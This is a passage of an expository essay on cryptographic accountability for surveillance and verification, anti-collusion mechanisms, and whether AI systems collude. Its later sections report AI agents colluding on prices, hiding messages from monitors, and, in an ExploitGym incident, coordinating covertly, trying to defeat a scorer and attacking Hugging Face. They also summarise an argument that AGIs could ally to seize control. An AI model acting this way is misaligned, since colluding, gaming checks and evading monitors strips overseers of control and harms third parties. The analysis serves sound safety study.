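Without technical help, these aims conflict. A driver who shows her licence to prove her age also reveals her name and address, but if she cut out the date of birth and showed only that, nobody could verify it. An overseer who checks everything on the public's behalf ends up knowing more than anyone else, which brings back the problem of monitoring the monitor. Cryptography eases both difficulties. The driver can prove that she is old enough without revealing anything else, and an auditor can run an agreed test for fraud on accounts that he cannot read. Because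 he learns only the result, he has less information to sell or use for blackmail. But nothing can stop people from copying what they are allowed to see.

Flow governance is harder to leave to technology. Software can require five signatures for a change, but people have to choose who signs. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that a malevolent organisation could satisfy every privacy requirement and still use the results to manipulate people. Whether a flow of information is ideal therefore depends on whose interests are considered.

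### Finding one phone among 150,000

To catch a group of robbers known as the High Country Bandits, the FBI collected phone records from the areas of the robberies. One phone had been active in all the relevant places at the relevant times, and its owner turned out to be one of the robbers. The FBI also obtained the numbers of about 150,000 bystanders.

Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014), in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, designed a search of phone companies' lists that would reveal only the phones on every list. The companies encrypt their lists, and several agencies, such as an investigator, a court and an oversight body, hold keys. Each agency then adds its own encryption to every number, using a cipher that gives the same result whichever agency goes first. Suppose one agency cubes each number, another raises it to the fifth power, and both keep only the remainder after division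 by 23. Phone 5 becomes 10 and then 19. In the opposite order, it becomes 20 and then 19. The same phone therefore gets the same code on every list, so the agencies can find the codes that appear on all the lists without knowing whose they are, and decrypt only those.

Investigators learn nothing unless every agency takes part. The agencies can also count the matches first and refuse to decrypt them if there are more than the warrant allows. The designers want officials to publish statistics on these searches and eventually notify the people targeted.

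An early version took just under two hours to search the records of 150,000 users, and a more careful one took about ten and a half minutes. That is fast enough for investigating a robbery but slow for mass surveillance. Quartz's *Researchers say you can surveil everyone and see only the criminals* cites National Security Agency documents about a programme that can capture up to 5 billion phone location records a day. If search time grows in proportion to the number of records, the faster version would take about eight months to search one day's records on the same equipment, though an agency could shorten that by buying more computers.

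A match does not prove guilt, since a courier might have passed all the banks. More seriously, the same search could identify everyone who attended three particular demonstrations. The only protection is for at least one agency to refuse.

### Making secret orders answerable

American courts often seal surveillance orders and forbid companies to tell the people affected. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complains that courts forget to unseal the orders and that hardly anyone has both the knowledge and the incentive to appeal. Most public statistics on surveillance come from the companies. In 2016, Google reported 27,850 requests from US law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts. Some surveillance has no valid order. A Brooklyn prosecutor, for example, forged judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest.

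Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, propose a public ledger that anyone can read and nobody can edit.

1. A judge who issues an order posts a commitment to it (the digital sealed envelope) and the date on which the seal expires.
2. The law enforcement agency posts a commitment to its request for data, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches a judge's order.
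3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over, with a proof that it supplied only what the order and the request cover.
4. When the seal expires, the public can demand that the judge open the commitment, and check that the order is the original one.

The prosecutor would have had no genuine order to match. If revealing which order a request matches is too risky, the agency can instead prove that the request matches one of the orders from the past month. The courts can also publish totals without pooling their files. Each judge splits the relevant figures into twelve shares, one for each regional court of appeals, and the figures stay secret unless all twelve courts conspire.

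In the phone search, an investigator cannot read the records without the other agencies, but with the ledger, the company already has the data and can hand it over without posting anything. The public gets a proof only about recorded actions, which can expose a dishonest agency if the company is honest, or a dishonest company if the agency is honest. If both are dishonest, they can post nothing, or post entries that are false but consistent. Frankle and colleagues leave this case to the courts, where a judge can ask to see the ledger entries before admitting the data as evidence. That doesn't help if the agency wants the data to intimidate people rather than prosecute them. The design also relies on the courts to follow the protocol.

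*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, by Goldwasser and Park, applies similar tools to laws that the public may not read. Officials could prove that they followed such a law, but citizens still couldn't judge whether the law was tolerable. According to SciLogs, Peter Ryan, a security researcher who once worked with the British intelligence agency GCHQ, suggested a cruder guarantee, under which agencies might monitor only, say, 5 per cent of traffic and the public could verify that they kept to the limit. This would force agencies to set priorities, but it wouldn't restrict whom they watch. Five per cent of the world's people is 400 million, enough to include every journalist and opposition politician.

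### Checking a warhead without learning its design

Arms inspectors need to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real nuclear warhead, but the measurements that would convince them also reveal how to build one. In a 2014 article in *Nature*, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed comparing the object with a reference warhead without showing the inspectors the measurements of either. The reference could be, for example, a warhead the inspectors pick at random from deployed missiles.

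The owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total. Neutrons then pass through the object being tested and strike the detectors. If a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons reach one detector and 600 reach another, the owner loads the first with 700 and the second with 400, and the inspectors read 1,000 on both. A fake that lets 450 neutrons reach the first detector produces a reading of 1,150.

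The owner could cheat by loading 550 into the detectors for the fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors toss a coin to decide which set goes behind which object. If they put the set prepared for the fake behind the reference warhead, they read 850 there and 1,150 behind the fake. A cheat therefore has an even chance of being caught in each test, and less than one chance in a thousand of passing ten tests with fresh detectors.

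The random variation in the readings must not reveal anything either. A count that averages 300 typically varies by about 17, and one that averages 1,000 by about 32. If the owner always loaded exactly 700, inspectors could use the variation in the readings to estimate how many neutrons came through. So the owner has to vary the loads randomly too.

The inspectors learn nothing unless the owner cooperates, and then they learn only whether the two objects match. The test cannot show that no other warheads are hidden elsewhere, and if the reference warhead is a fake, a similar fake will pass. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues tried the method in 2016 on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes, which are far simpler than warheads.

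### Apple's plan to scan photographs

In August 2021, Apple announced that American iPhones would check photographs for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to its iCloud storage service. The phone would calculate a short fingerprint of each photograph, designed to stay the same if somebody resized the picture, and compare it with an encrypted list. The list would include only fingerprints supplied by at least two child-protection organisations under different governments.

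Apple would learn nothing about an account until it had about 30 matches. Each match would release one share of a decryption key, as in secret sharing. With enough shares, Apple's staff could view low-resolution copies of the matching pictures and report the owner. The owner would only have to use iCloud for this to work. Apple also planned to publish a fingerprint of the whole list so that people could check that every phone used the same one.

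It claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account was less than one in a trillion per year. A test on 100 million innocent photographs had produced three false matches, but it assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. If false matches are independent, a threshold of 15 would be enough to meet the claim even for somebody with a million photographs, so the threshold of 30 left a wide margin. But they may not be independent, because people often take dozens of nearly identical pictures. Someone may also create false matches deliberately. Within weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted the fingerprinting software and produced pairs of quite different pictures with the same fingerprint.

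*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) examines such "client-side scanning", in which a person's own device searches for targeted material and reveals little or nothing if it finds none. The paper argues that this scanning can fail, be evaded and be abused. The main objection, which would apply even if the software never made a mistake, is that a promise to search only for listed items does not control who changes the list. If a government forced Apple to add pictures of a protest banner, the phones would find those pictures just as accurately and keep everyone else's photographs just as private.

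Apple said that it would refuse such demands. It may have been sincere, but people would have had to trust it to keep its word, because the cryptography offered no protection against those demands. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023, Apple executive Erik Neuenschwander explained that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance, which was close to what critics had argued.

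### Who can change the list?

One reply is to require several keyholders to approve every change. Apple's rule about two organisations was a version of this, and it would have stopped a single government from adding pictures through its own national organisation. Two allied governments could still have cooperated to add them. The keyholders also need to understand what they are approving, which is difficult if each entry is a string of digits and few people may lawfully look at the picture behind it. Monitoring could also expand without a conspiracy. After a terrorist attack, every keyholder might sincerely agree to add terrorist material, and they would then have to decide what counts as terrorist.

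A public log of changes to the list would make it harder to expand the list secretly. Phones could reject any list that did not appear in the log, so nobody could send a special list to one dissident. But the log might show only that 2,000 entries had been added last month. Publishing the entries themselves would help offenders avoid detection, and if the list described dangerous pathogens, it might help somebody make one. Inspectors could examine a random sample instead, but the public would have to trust the inspectors. Making a change public also does no good if nobody has the power to reverse it.

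How easily monitors can repurpose a tool also matters. A dog that detects explosives needs retraining before it can find anything else, and the warhead detectors can only compare objects, but a phone that checks a list needs only a new file to search for something else. For the gravest dangers, there is a good case for purpose-built sensors even if general-purpose ones are cheaper. Nielsen's sense of "provable" leaves room for practical safeguards because no theorem covers institutional ones of this kind.

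Monitoring powers can have an expiry date too, and the European Union has recently shown how much difference one can make.

### Europe's expiring permission to scan

Since 2021, a temporary exemption from EU privacy law has let messaging companies scan private messages for child sexual abuse. In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a permanent law, which critics call "Chat Control". It would have let authorities order companies to scan messages, including those with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and the recipient can read. National governments could not agree on compulsory scanning. According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, Denmark, which was chairing their negotiations, proposed in October 2025 to drop compulsory scanning and make the exemption permanent.

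The exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026 after the European Parliament declined to extend it unconditionally. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations* reports that Catherine De Bolle, the head of the EU police agency Europol, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations. On 9 July, members of the Parliament voted 314 to 276 in favour of rejecting the governments' text for reviving the exemption. But Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* explains that rejection at that stage required 360 votes, so the revival went ahead. The exemption now runs until April 2028.

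The expiry helped the Parliament obtain an exclusion for end-to-end encrypted messages, even before the sender's device encrypts them. Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* notes that this rules out client-side scanning, which the old exemption had permitted. But the exemption lapsed for less than four months, and the voting rule counted absent and abstaining members as accepting its revival. An expiry date is a stronger limit if absences and abstentions count against renewal.

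The permanent law was still unsettled in early December 2026. The Parliament wants searches to target particular people and require a judge's approval, as Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. It also wants to limit searches to known images. At least nine governments want voluntary scanning to cover new images and grooming as well, according to a German diplomatic cable described in anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). Negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages. But Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that under a leaked proposal from Ireland, which now chairs the governments' negotiations, the rules on voluntary scanning would no longer explicitly protect these messages. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow client-side scanning. The next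 round of negotiations was due on 8 December.

This evidence only partly supports the fear that a monitor's remit always grows. Governments have pressed for wider scanning, but they dropped compulsory orders from their position, and the temporary exemption became narrower. The disputed extensions also concern the same group of crimes, not political speech. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection charity, also has a serious argument for scanning, which is that the scale of abuse makes it a mistake to search only individual suspects.

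Software can detect known abuse images by matching them against a list, but to detect new images or grooming, it has to judge whether a picture is abusive or a conversation is predatory. More than 600 scientists wrote in an open letter that nobody can currently do this reliably "with error rates below a few percent", as TechRadar's *Chat Control* reports.

### Eight thousand false alarms

Even a small error rate can make most alarms false when almost everyone is innocent. Suppose a system watches all eight billion people for plots to cause mass death. Each year it detects nine real plots and raises one false alarm per million people. That makes 8,000 false alarms, so only 9 of 8,009 alarms, or about 0.1 per cent, are real.

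| False alarms per person per year | Total false alarms | Share of alarms that are real, with nine plots detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 0.00001% |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 53% |

Whether 8,000 false alarms a year, or about 22 a day worldwide, are acceptable depends on what each one triggers. If a judge then considers a brief inspection of a laboratory, that many false alarms seems acceptable for stopping nine plots. But if the system responds by sending in robots, as the active shield might, it attacks thousands of innocent people every year.

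A second test that clears 999 of every 1,000 innocent people and misses no plots would cut the false alarms to 8 and keep all 9 real ones. But it has to use evidence that the same innocent explanation wouldn't also make look suspicious. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may look suspicious both from its orders and from what is in its freezers. Apple could reduce errors by waiting for 30 matches, since people who collect illegal images tend to have many. But someone preparing a single attack may leave only one trace, so a monitor that waited for more might not act in time.

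False alarms also help dishonest monitors disguise abuse. Suppose officials want to search ten political opponents a year and record each search as the result of an alarm. The yearly number of false alarms would vary by about 90 by chance, so ten more would not be noticeable in published statistics. The opponents' innocence would not look odd either, because nearly everyone the system flags is innocent. To expose the officials, somebody would have to require proof that each alarm came from the agreed test and was based on genuine data.

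## How can collusion be made hard or unprofitable?

Officials who record searches of their opponents as false alarms need whoever checks the alarms to play along. The two sides then have to keep a secret bargain that no court will enforce. Colluders therefore face many of the same problems as the villages that agreed to share a river. They need four things:

- a common gain
- a way to coordinate, with or without words
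- a way to detect cheating among themselves
- a way to punish it

A price-fixing cartel shows how these work together. Suppose two firms each earn 10 a quarter by keeping prices high. A firm that secretly offers discounts earns 16 a quarter until its rival finds out, then both compete and earn 4 each. Cheating therefore gains the firm 6 each quarter before discovery and loses it 6 each quarter afterward. If each quarter counts nine tenths as much as the one before, cheating pays only if discovery takes at least seven quarters. Anything that lets the firms see each other's prices sooner makes the cartel more stable.

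### Published prices in the Danish concrete market

Danish producers of ready-mixed concrete had high list prices but gave customers confidential discounts, which averaged more than a quarter of the list price. In October 1993 the Danish competition authority decided to collect invoices from 18 plants and publish what each one really charged, hoping that customers would use the information to bargain. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reports that average prices for the two published grades of concrete instead rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, while inflation was 1 or 2 per cent.

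The change was clearest around Aarhus, where four plants had nearly the whole market. The authority published January's prices on 8 April 1994 and April's on 5 July. Between April and July, prices at these plants rose by 20 to 25 per cent. Prices had varied by up to 30 per cent around their average, but that variation eventually shrank to between 2 and 4 per cent.

The firms probably could not have arranged this alone, because a member that secretly gave discounts would also have had a reason to report false prices to the trade association. The authority's invoices let the firms monitor one another using prices they could all trust.

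Construction was recovering from a recession, which might have pushed prices up, although the industry had a lot of spare capacity, wages and energy prices had barely moved, and cement had become cheaper. Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before 1994 or from regions without publication, so they cannot rule out other causes. Still, a recovery would not easily explain why the prices converged. Prices also rose less in Copenhagen, where the authority sampled only half of the plants. The authority stopped publishing prices in 1996.

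Mutual monitoring can therefore help a cartel as well as its opponents. If everyone can read every sluice gauge, three conspiring villages can check that none of them is taking more than its agreed share of the stolen water. This is a reason to publish only what is needed to identify a violation, as the spear check does. But even with the spear check, a village can privately open its commitment to an ally to prove how strong it is, since evidence that would convince an inspector will usually convince an accomplice too.

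### Five kinds of countermeasure

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the measures people use against collusion into five groups. Each makes it harder for colluders to get something they need.

| Measure | Example | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The European Commission fined truck manufacturers €2.93 billion in 2016 | The common gain |
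| Leniency and whistleblowing | The first firm to confess escapes punishment | Trust in one another's silence |
| Monitoring and auditing | Software searches bids for public contracts for suspicious patterns | Secrecy |
| Market design | Sealed bids replace open auctions | Coordination and the detection of cheating |
| Governance | Agencies rotate staff, and bidders certify that they did not consult rivals | Long relationships and easy denials |

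A small change in auction rules, such as sealing the bids, can make collusion harder. In an open auction with rising bids, members of a bidding ring can signal to each other through their bids and immediately outbid anyone who breaks the agreement. With sealed bids, a member can break the agreement and win before the others find out.

Newcomers can also disrupt collusion. Three French mobile operators avoided offering cheap brands until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered the market in 2012. The three then launched their own to protect their market share. Admitting new members to a mutual monitoring scheme might have a similar effect, as long as the existing members don't choose them.

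### Closing the channels

Ordinary secure multi-party computation limits what conspirators can learn or falsify, but it assumes that they can talk to each other throughout. In some settings, talking alone can give them an unfair advantage, as when two poker players secretly tell each other their cards, which helps them a lot even if nobody can tamper with the deal.

Participants can still collude when every other means of communication is cut off, because the protocol's own messages can carry hidden ones. In the earlier zero-knowledge proof, a village picked a random number *k* and sent the remainder of 2ᵏ after division by 23. If *k* is 9, the remainder is 6, and if *k* is 8, it is 3. The village could agree with an ally beforehand that an even remainder means "yes" and an odd one means "no", then choose *k* to fit its answer. Nobody else could object, since 8 and 9 are both valid random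 choices. Hiding a message inside an innocent one is called steganography. Secure protocols need randomness, and any protocol with enough randomness has room for hidden messages that nobody can detect.

Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005), in *Collusion-Free Protocols*, get round this by finishing with the randomness before anyone has a secret worth passing on. For poker, their method works roughly as follows:

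1. Before the deal, the players generate all the random numbers they will need. They can hide messages at this stage, but nobody has any cards yet, so they can only say things that they could have agreed the night before.
2. Each player writes an unpredictable number for every other player, seals it in an envelope and puts it on the table. Only when all the envelopes are there does anyone open one. The numbers a player receives help to determine that player's secret key, so no accomplice can know the key in advance and use it to read secrets from later proofs.
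3. Once play begins, every message is public and none is random. For each move a player might make, there is exactly one message that the others will accept. If a player sends anything else, the honest players stop the game.

Players can still communicate through their moves, for example by raising a bet, but the rules of poker already allow that. Lepinski and colleagues prove that collusion-free protocols exist for every finite game in which everyone sees every move. They also prove that the envelopes are necessary, because public messages alone are not enough, and that the method can fail if some moves are hidden. For example, no collusion-free protocol exists for a version of poker where the others see how many cards a player exchanges but not which ones.

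The guarantee applies only while the protocol is running. Players can still plan beforehand, compare notes afterwards, and signal during the game by coughing or winking. It would therefore be of little use to villagers who can meet every evening. It is more useful when somebody can isolate the parties, for example by putting bidders in separate rooms or running programs on separate machines. *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model* considers an auction in which the auctioneer goes from room to room collecting bids, and suggests that a server could do the same by carrying all the messages. But the parties then have to trust the server not to help conspirators communicate.

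### Votes that nobody can sell

Isolating the parties does not help if they have already made a deal, but the deal is worth little if none of them can tell whether the others kept it. This uncertainty matters particularly when many parties vote on whether somebody broke a rule.

Votes are cheap to buy because a voter who sells her vote gets the whole bribe but suffers only a small part of the harm it does. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, makes this argument in *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020). Suppose 101 villages vote on whether to stop a mine that would do 10 of damage to each of them. If each village thinks its vote has a one in ten chance of deciding the result, it expects to lose an average of 1 by selling. The mine's owner can then buy a majority of 51 votes for a little over 51, although the mine would do 1,010 of damage.

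Bribing a majority costs more if the owner cannot check how anyone voted. He can still promise to pay each of 51 villages if the mine goes ahead, but each would then be paid however it voted. A village's vote matters only when it decides the result, and in that case voting for the mine gains it the bribe and loses it 10. It will therefore vote for the mine only if the bribe is more than 10, so a majority costs over 510. If the mine is worth 300 to its owner, the secret ballot makes bribery unprofitable.

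*Receipt-Freeness in Large-scale Elections without Untappable Channels* calls a voting system receipt-free if a voter neither receives nor can construct proof of how she voted. A curtain around a polling booth achieves this fairly well, but electronic voting makes it harder. If a voter encrypts her own ballot, she can give a vote buyer the random numbers she used, and the buyer can repeat the encryption and compare the result with the ballot on record. One solution is a tamper-proof device that encrypts the ballot with random numbers the voter never sees. Moran and Naor's scheme in *Receipt-Free Universally-Verifiable Voting with Everlasting Privacy* lets anyone verify the count without giving voters proof of how they voted, but it still assumes a private booth.

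People who vote over a blockchain have no booth, and everything they post is public. Buterin's proposal for this case is *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*, which lets voters secretly cancel a vote they have sold:

1. Each voter registers a key for signing votes.
2. Voters post signed votes that only an operator can decrypt.
3. A voter can also post an encrypted message that replaces her key. Any later vote signed with the old key doesn't count, though it looks the same to everyone except the operator.
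4. After voting closes, the operator decrypts the messages, discards the invalid votes and publishes the total, with a zero-knowledge proof that the count followed the rules.

A voter can show a buyer a vote signed with her registered key, but the buyer can't tell whether she had already replaced that key. The operator can't falsify the count or leave out valid votes, but it can tell the buyer who cheated him, so the protection against bribery depends on one honest operator. A reply to *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure* objected to this centralisation. Splitting the operator's key among several holders would help, but the scheme would again have to assume that the holders don't collude.

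Vote sellers may also be able to prove that they cannot secretly break the deal. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) argues that every scheme in which people generate their own keys in an untrusted setting is open to vote buying and coercion. For example, a voter could let a secure chip generate her key and control it on the buyer's behalf. She would never know the key, so she could not use it without the buyer's knowledge.

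Secret votes also conflict with a metanorm, because villages cannot penalise another village for protecting a guilty ally if nobody knows how it voted. Perhaps the villages should vote on guilt in secret but enforce the verdict openly, since everyone can see which of them march. This would protect voters from bribes and threats without letting any village shirk enforcement unnoticed.

### Making colluders afraid of each other

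Conspirators often hold the best evidence against one another. Leniency policies take advantage of this by letting off the first to confess. MAN revealed the truck cartel it belonged to and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

Suppose two colluders each gain 10. The authorities have a 10 per cent chance of discovering them, in which case each forfeits the gain and loses a further 60. Staying silent is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 on average. A colluder who confesses in return for immunity forfeits the gain but avoids the penalty, so confessing is worth 0. Each therefore does better by staying silent if offered only immunity, but does better by confessing if also offered a reward of 6.

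Immunity is more attractive to a colluder who fears that the other will confess first. If the colluder puts the chance of that at *x*, silence is worth 3(1 − *x*) − 60*x*, or 3 − 63*x*, which is negative if *x* is more than 1/21, a little under 5 per cent. So immunity can break up a conspiracy only if its members have at least slight doubts about each other.

The reward may have to be larger if the collusion would otherwise continue. Suppose the two colluders expect to collude every season until the authorities discover them, and each season counts nine tenths as much as the one before. The value of silence, *V*, is then 3 + 0.9 × 0.9 × *V*, which makes *V* about 15.8. A reward of 6 no longer tempts either colluder, but a reward of 16 does.

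Evidence from real cartels is encouraging. Nathan Miller examined two decades of American cases in a 2009 article in the *American Economic Review*. After the United States strengthened its leniency policy in 1993, the authorities discovered more cartels at first and then fewer than before. His model predicts this pattern if leniency exposes existing cartels and discourages new ones. The later fall could also mean that cartels had learned to hide better, but that would not explain the initial rise. The American policy offers immunity but no reward, so these cases mainly show that fear of being reported by a partner can be enough to deter collusion.

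Rewards can also be abused. Two firms could collude just to collect the reward, taking turns reporting each other. In the example, they would lose overall, because one gains 16 while the other pays 60. But if the firm that takes the blame is a shell company with no money, its owner keeps the 16 and nobody pays the penalty. Idowu and colleagues see a similar problem with AI agents, since a developer can replace a punished agent with a slightly altered copy. They also warn that agents might file false reports against competitors. Rewards are therefore safest when the evidence is hard to fake and the authorities can collect the penalties.

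Cryptography can sometimes supply evidence of collusion, even when conspirators quietly pool their shares of a secret. Faust, Lizurej, Mielniczuk and a co-author propose a form of secret sharing in which every illegal reconstruction produces proof of the misconduct. The scheme assumes that some calculations can be done efficiently by one machine but cannot practically be divided among several machines that distrust each other. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) presents protocols that let a colluder publish a cryptographic proof against the others.

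They also consider a response called "smart collusion", in which conspirators sign up to an automatic contract that penalises anyone who reports. The contract can work even against anonymous reports, because it can confiscate everybody's deposit if a report appears. In the one-season example, losing a deposit of 4 reduces the reward for reporting from 6 to 2, which is less than the 3 from staying silent. The authorities could then offer more than 7, and the conspirators could increase their deposits again.

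Kelkar and colleagues prove that no protocol is secure against unlimited contracts of this kind, but one of their protocols requires only a small deposit and protects against conspirators whose deposits are roughly *t* times as large, where *t* is the number of conspirators the system has to resist. Gong (2025) similarly reports in *A Note Comparing Three Incentive Designs Against Privacy-Targeted Collusion* that collusion can be prevented if and only if the penalties for reporting it are limited. States can threaten each other with far more than the loss of a deposit, so these protocols probably suit companies and software better than states.

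### Reports that wait for a second witness

Honest witnesses may also stay silent because they don't want to be the only accuser. Suppose an engineer who reports a powerful laboratory alone loses 5 through retaliation, but two who report together are believed and gain 2 each. Two engineers who both know of a violation may then wait for each other indefinitely.

A matching escrow keeps each report sealed until another report names the same party. With the escrow, an engineer who files a report loses nothing if nobody else files and gains 2 if somebody does, so neither engineer has a reason to wait. Callisto, an American non-profit, developed such a system for reports of sexual assault. A version of secret sharing can prevent even the escrow's operators from reading a report that has no match. Each report about the same offender supplies one share of a key, and two shares unlock both reports.

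A conspirator could test the others' loyalty by filing a report about his own group and seeing whether it matches, so the escrow should notify an investigator of a match before it notifies the people who filed. Two liars can also produce a match, so the investigator still has to check the evidence. More importantly, a lone engineer may be the only person who knows about a dangerous pathogen, and that engineer's report should go straight to an inspector instead of waiting for a match.

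### Could diverse AI systems be prevented from colluding?

K. Eric Drexler argues that designers can make collusion among AI systems much harder than it is among people. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) considered how people could get reliable answers from systems that are far more capable than they are and that nobody can trust individually. Several systems would propose answers, others would look for mistakes and deception, and people would decide. Drexler answers the usual objection, that the systems would deceive people together, by arguing that such collusion depends on conditions designers can choose. He republished the argument, with new comments, in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

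| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|
| There are few systems | There are many |
| Some can succeed without the rest | A single defector can ruin the plan |
| They have similar histories and goals | They have different histories and opposed goals |
| Any of them can contact any other | Information flows only through a few limited channels |
| They make repeated decisions that the others can see | Each makes single decisions that the others can hardly see |
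| All of them know these facts | They don't share knowledge of their situation |

The conditions on the right weaken each thing that colluders need. Opposed goals reduce the common gain, limited channels obstruct coordination, and systems that cannot see each other's decisions cannot detect cheating. A system that doesn't remember earlier problems has difficulty punishing a defector. Drexler thinks designers have other practical reasons to prefer these conditions. For example, competing critics improve answers, and fixed models give more stable results.

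As with the five AI guardians, the risk of collusion depends heavily on whether the systems decide independently. Suppose any one of twenty critics could expose a deception, and each has an 80 per cent chance of joining it instead. If their choices are independent, all twenty join only about 1 per cent of the time. If they all reason the same way and reach the same decision, they all join 80 per cent of the time.

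*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that very capable systems with conflicting goals could still gain by taking control from people and dividing what they took. They might coordinate without exchanging messages, because better reasoning should make their thinking more alike and so let each predict what the others would decide. They might also check one another's intentions by reading each other's code, then build a successor that gave weight to all of their goals.

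If AI systems can exchange messages, they could hide them too well for people to notice. Adding another AI system to look for hidden messages may not help, because a message it finds could persuade it to collude too.

The essay also makes a simpler argument that does not require perfect prediction. Suppose a tribe tries to play two rival colonial powers against each other. The powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they meet with each other more often than with the tribe and understand each other better. Each time the tribe makes one power an offer, the other can make that power a better one. AI systems that can negotiate with each other much faster than with people might likewise agree to leave people out.

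This shows that groups can ally without a shared enemy, but the tribe's rivals were free to talk, had long memories and could make repeated offers. Drexler proposes to deny AI systems those advantages. A reader's reply to the essay adds that AI systems that care at least partly about people might ally with them against other AI systems, much as the democracies did in the Second World War. However, such systems may not exist or may not be strong enough.

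Drexler's conditions have drawbacks. Systems that cannot communicate may find it harder to cooperate on legitimate work and, as Idowu and colleagues point out, to report collusion. Developers also have commercial reasons to give AI agents long memories and let them talk freely.

To make his case, Drexler would have to show that separately built systems make independent choices, that people can verify a report from a system they don't trust, and that developers will maintain his conditions when relaxing them would be profitable. It would not be enough to show that systems fail to collude when they lack the ability to try.

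His critics would have to show that an alliance would benefit the systems, that the systems have goals beyond their current task, and that they can find a common plan through narrow channels without a shared history. They would also have to explain why each system would expect all the others to keep quiet, when any one of them could expose the plan and people might reward the one that did.

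## Do AI systems collude, and do they report one another?

### Pricing software

Simple pricing algorithms have learned to collude in simulations. In a 2020 article in the *American Economic Review*, Emilio Calvano and three colleagues let two algorithms compete in a simulated market. Each began by trying prices at random and gradually favoured those that had earned it the most. The algorithms could not exchange messages and nobody told them to cooperate, yet they ended up with about 85 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. With four sellers, the figure fell to 56 per cent. The algorithms also learned to punish cheating. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then raised their prices again over several rounds.

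The learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, and the result depends on how the algorithms are designed. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes later found that prices ended up close to competitive levels if the algorithms also calculated what they would have earned from prices they had not charged. Some evidence also comes from real markets. Stephanie Assad and three colleagues inferred from price patterns which German petrol stations had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it.

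Language models can keep prices high without the long training that Calvano's algorithms needed. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices in a market like Calvano's, and pairs of sellers reached high prices within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected the prices a lot, and the models' written plans mentioned avoiding price wars. In a 2025 study of simulated auctions, Kushal Agrawal and colleagues found that sellers colluded more when they could message each other, and that some models colluded more than others.

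In February 2026, the testing company Andon Labs described a more overt case. Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending-machine business with instructions to make as much money as possible, wrote to its three competitors, proposed common prices and got their agreement. It seems to have realised that the business was a simulation, so it might behave differently with real customers. In all these cases, collusion directly served the goal people had given the systems. The cases show that AI systems can find a profitable agreement, but provide little evidence about whether systems would side with each other against the people they work for.

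### Messages that people miss

When the AI system hinted at bad news by talking about clouds, its partner understood the hint. Hiding messages from a monitor that is looking for them appears to be harder. In 2025, Artur Zolkowski and colleagues found that leading models could not get even short messages past a monitor under ordinary conditions, though they could with extra help. That result is more than a year old, and newer models may be better at hiding messages.

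Models can also influence each other through data that looks meaningless to people. In another 2025 study, Alex Cloud and colleagues trained one model on data produced by another, and it picked up some of the other model's preferences even though the data seemed unrelated to them. This happened only when both came from the same original model. The result suggests that copies of a model may respond to signals that a differently built monitor cannot recognise, though this influence involves no agreement between the models.

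In the largest known case of unauthorised coordination, the agents left each other messages in abbreviated English in a place where nobody was looking, and needed no subtler method.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 discovered that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's investigators, one on loan from Redwood Research, had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

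The agents that turned to the message board usually had tasks they could not solve. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken into in the intended way. The agents soon worked out how to generate the correct answers anyway, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had not included that check, but the agents spent days trying to defeat it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

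The agents coordinated in fairly sophisticated ways. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents agreed on signals for pausing or vetoing an action. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, they began signing messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for this. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. One agent with a large budget left was reluctant to end its run for such an experiment, but others persuaded it.

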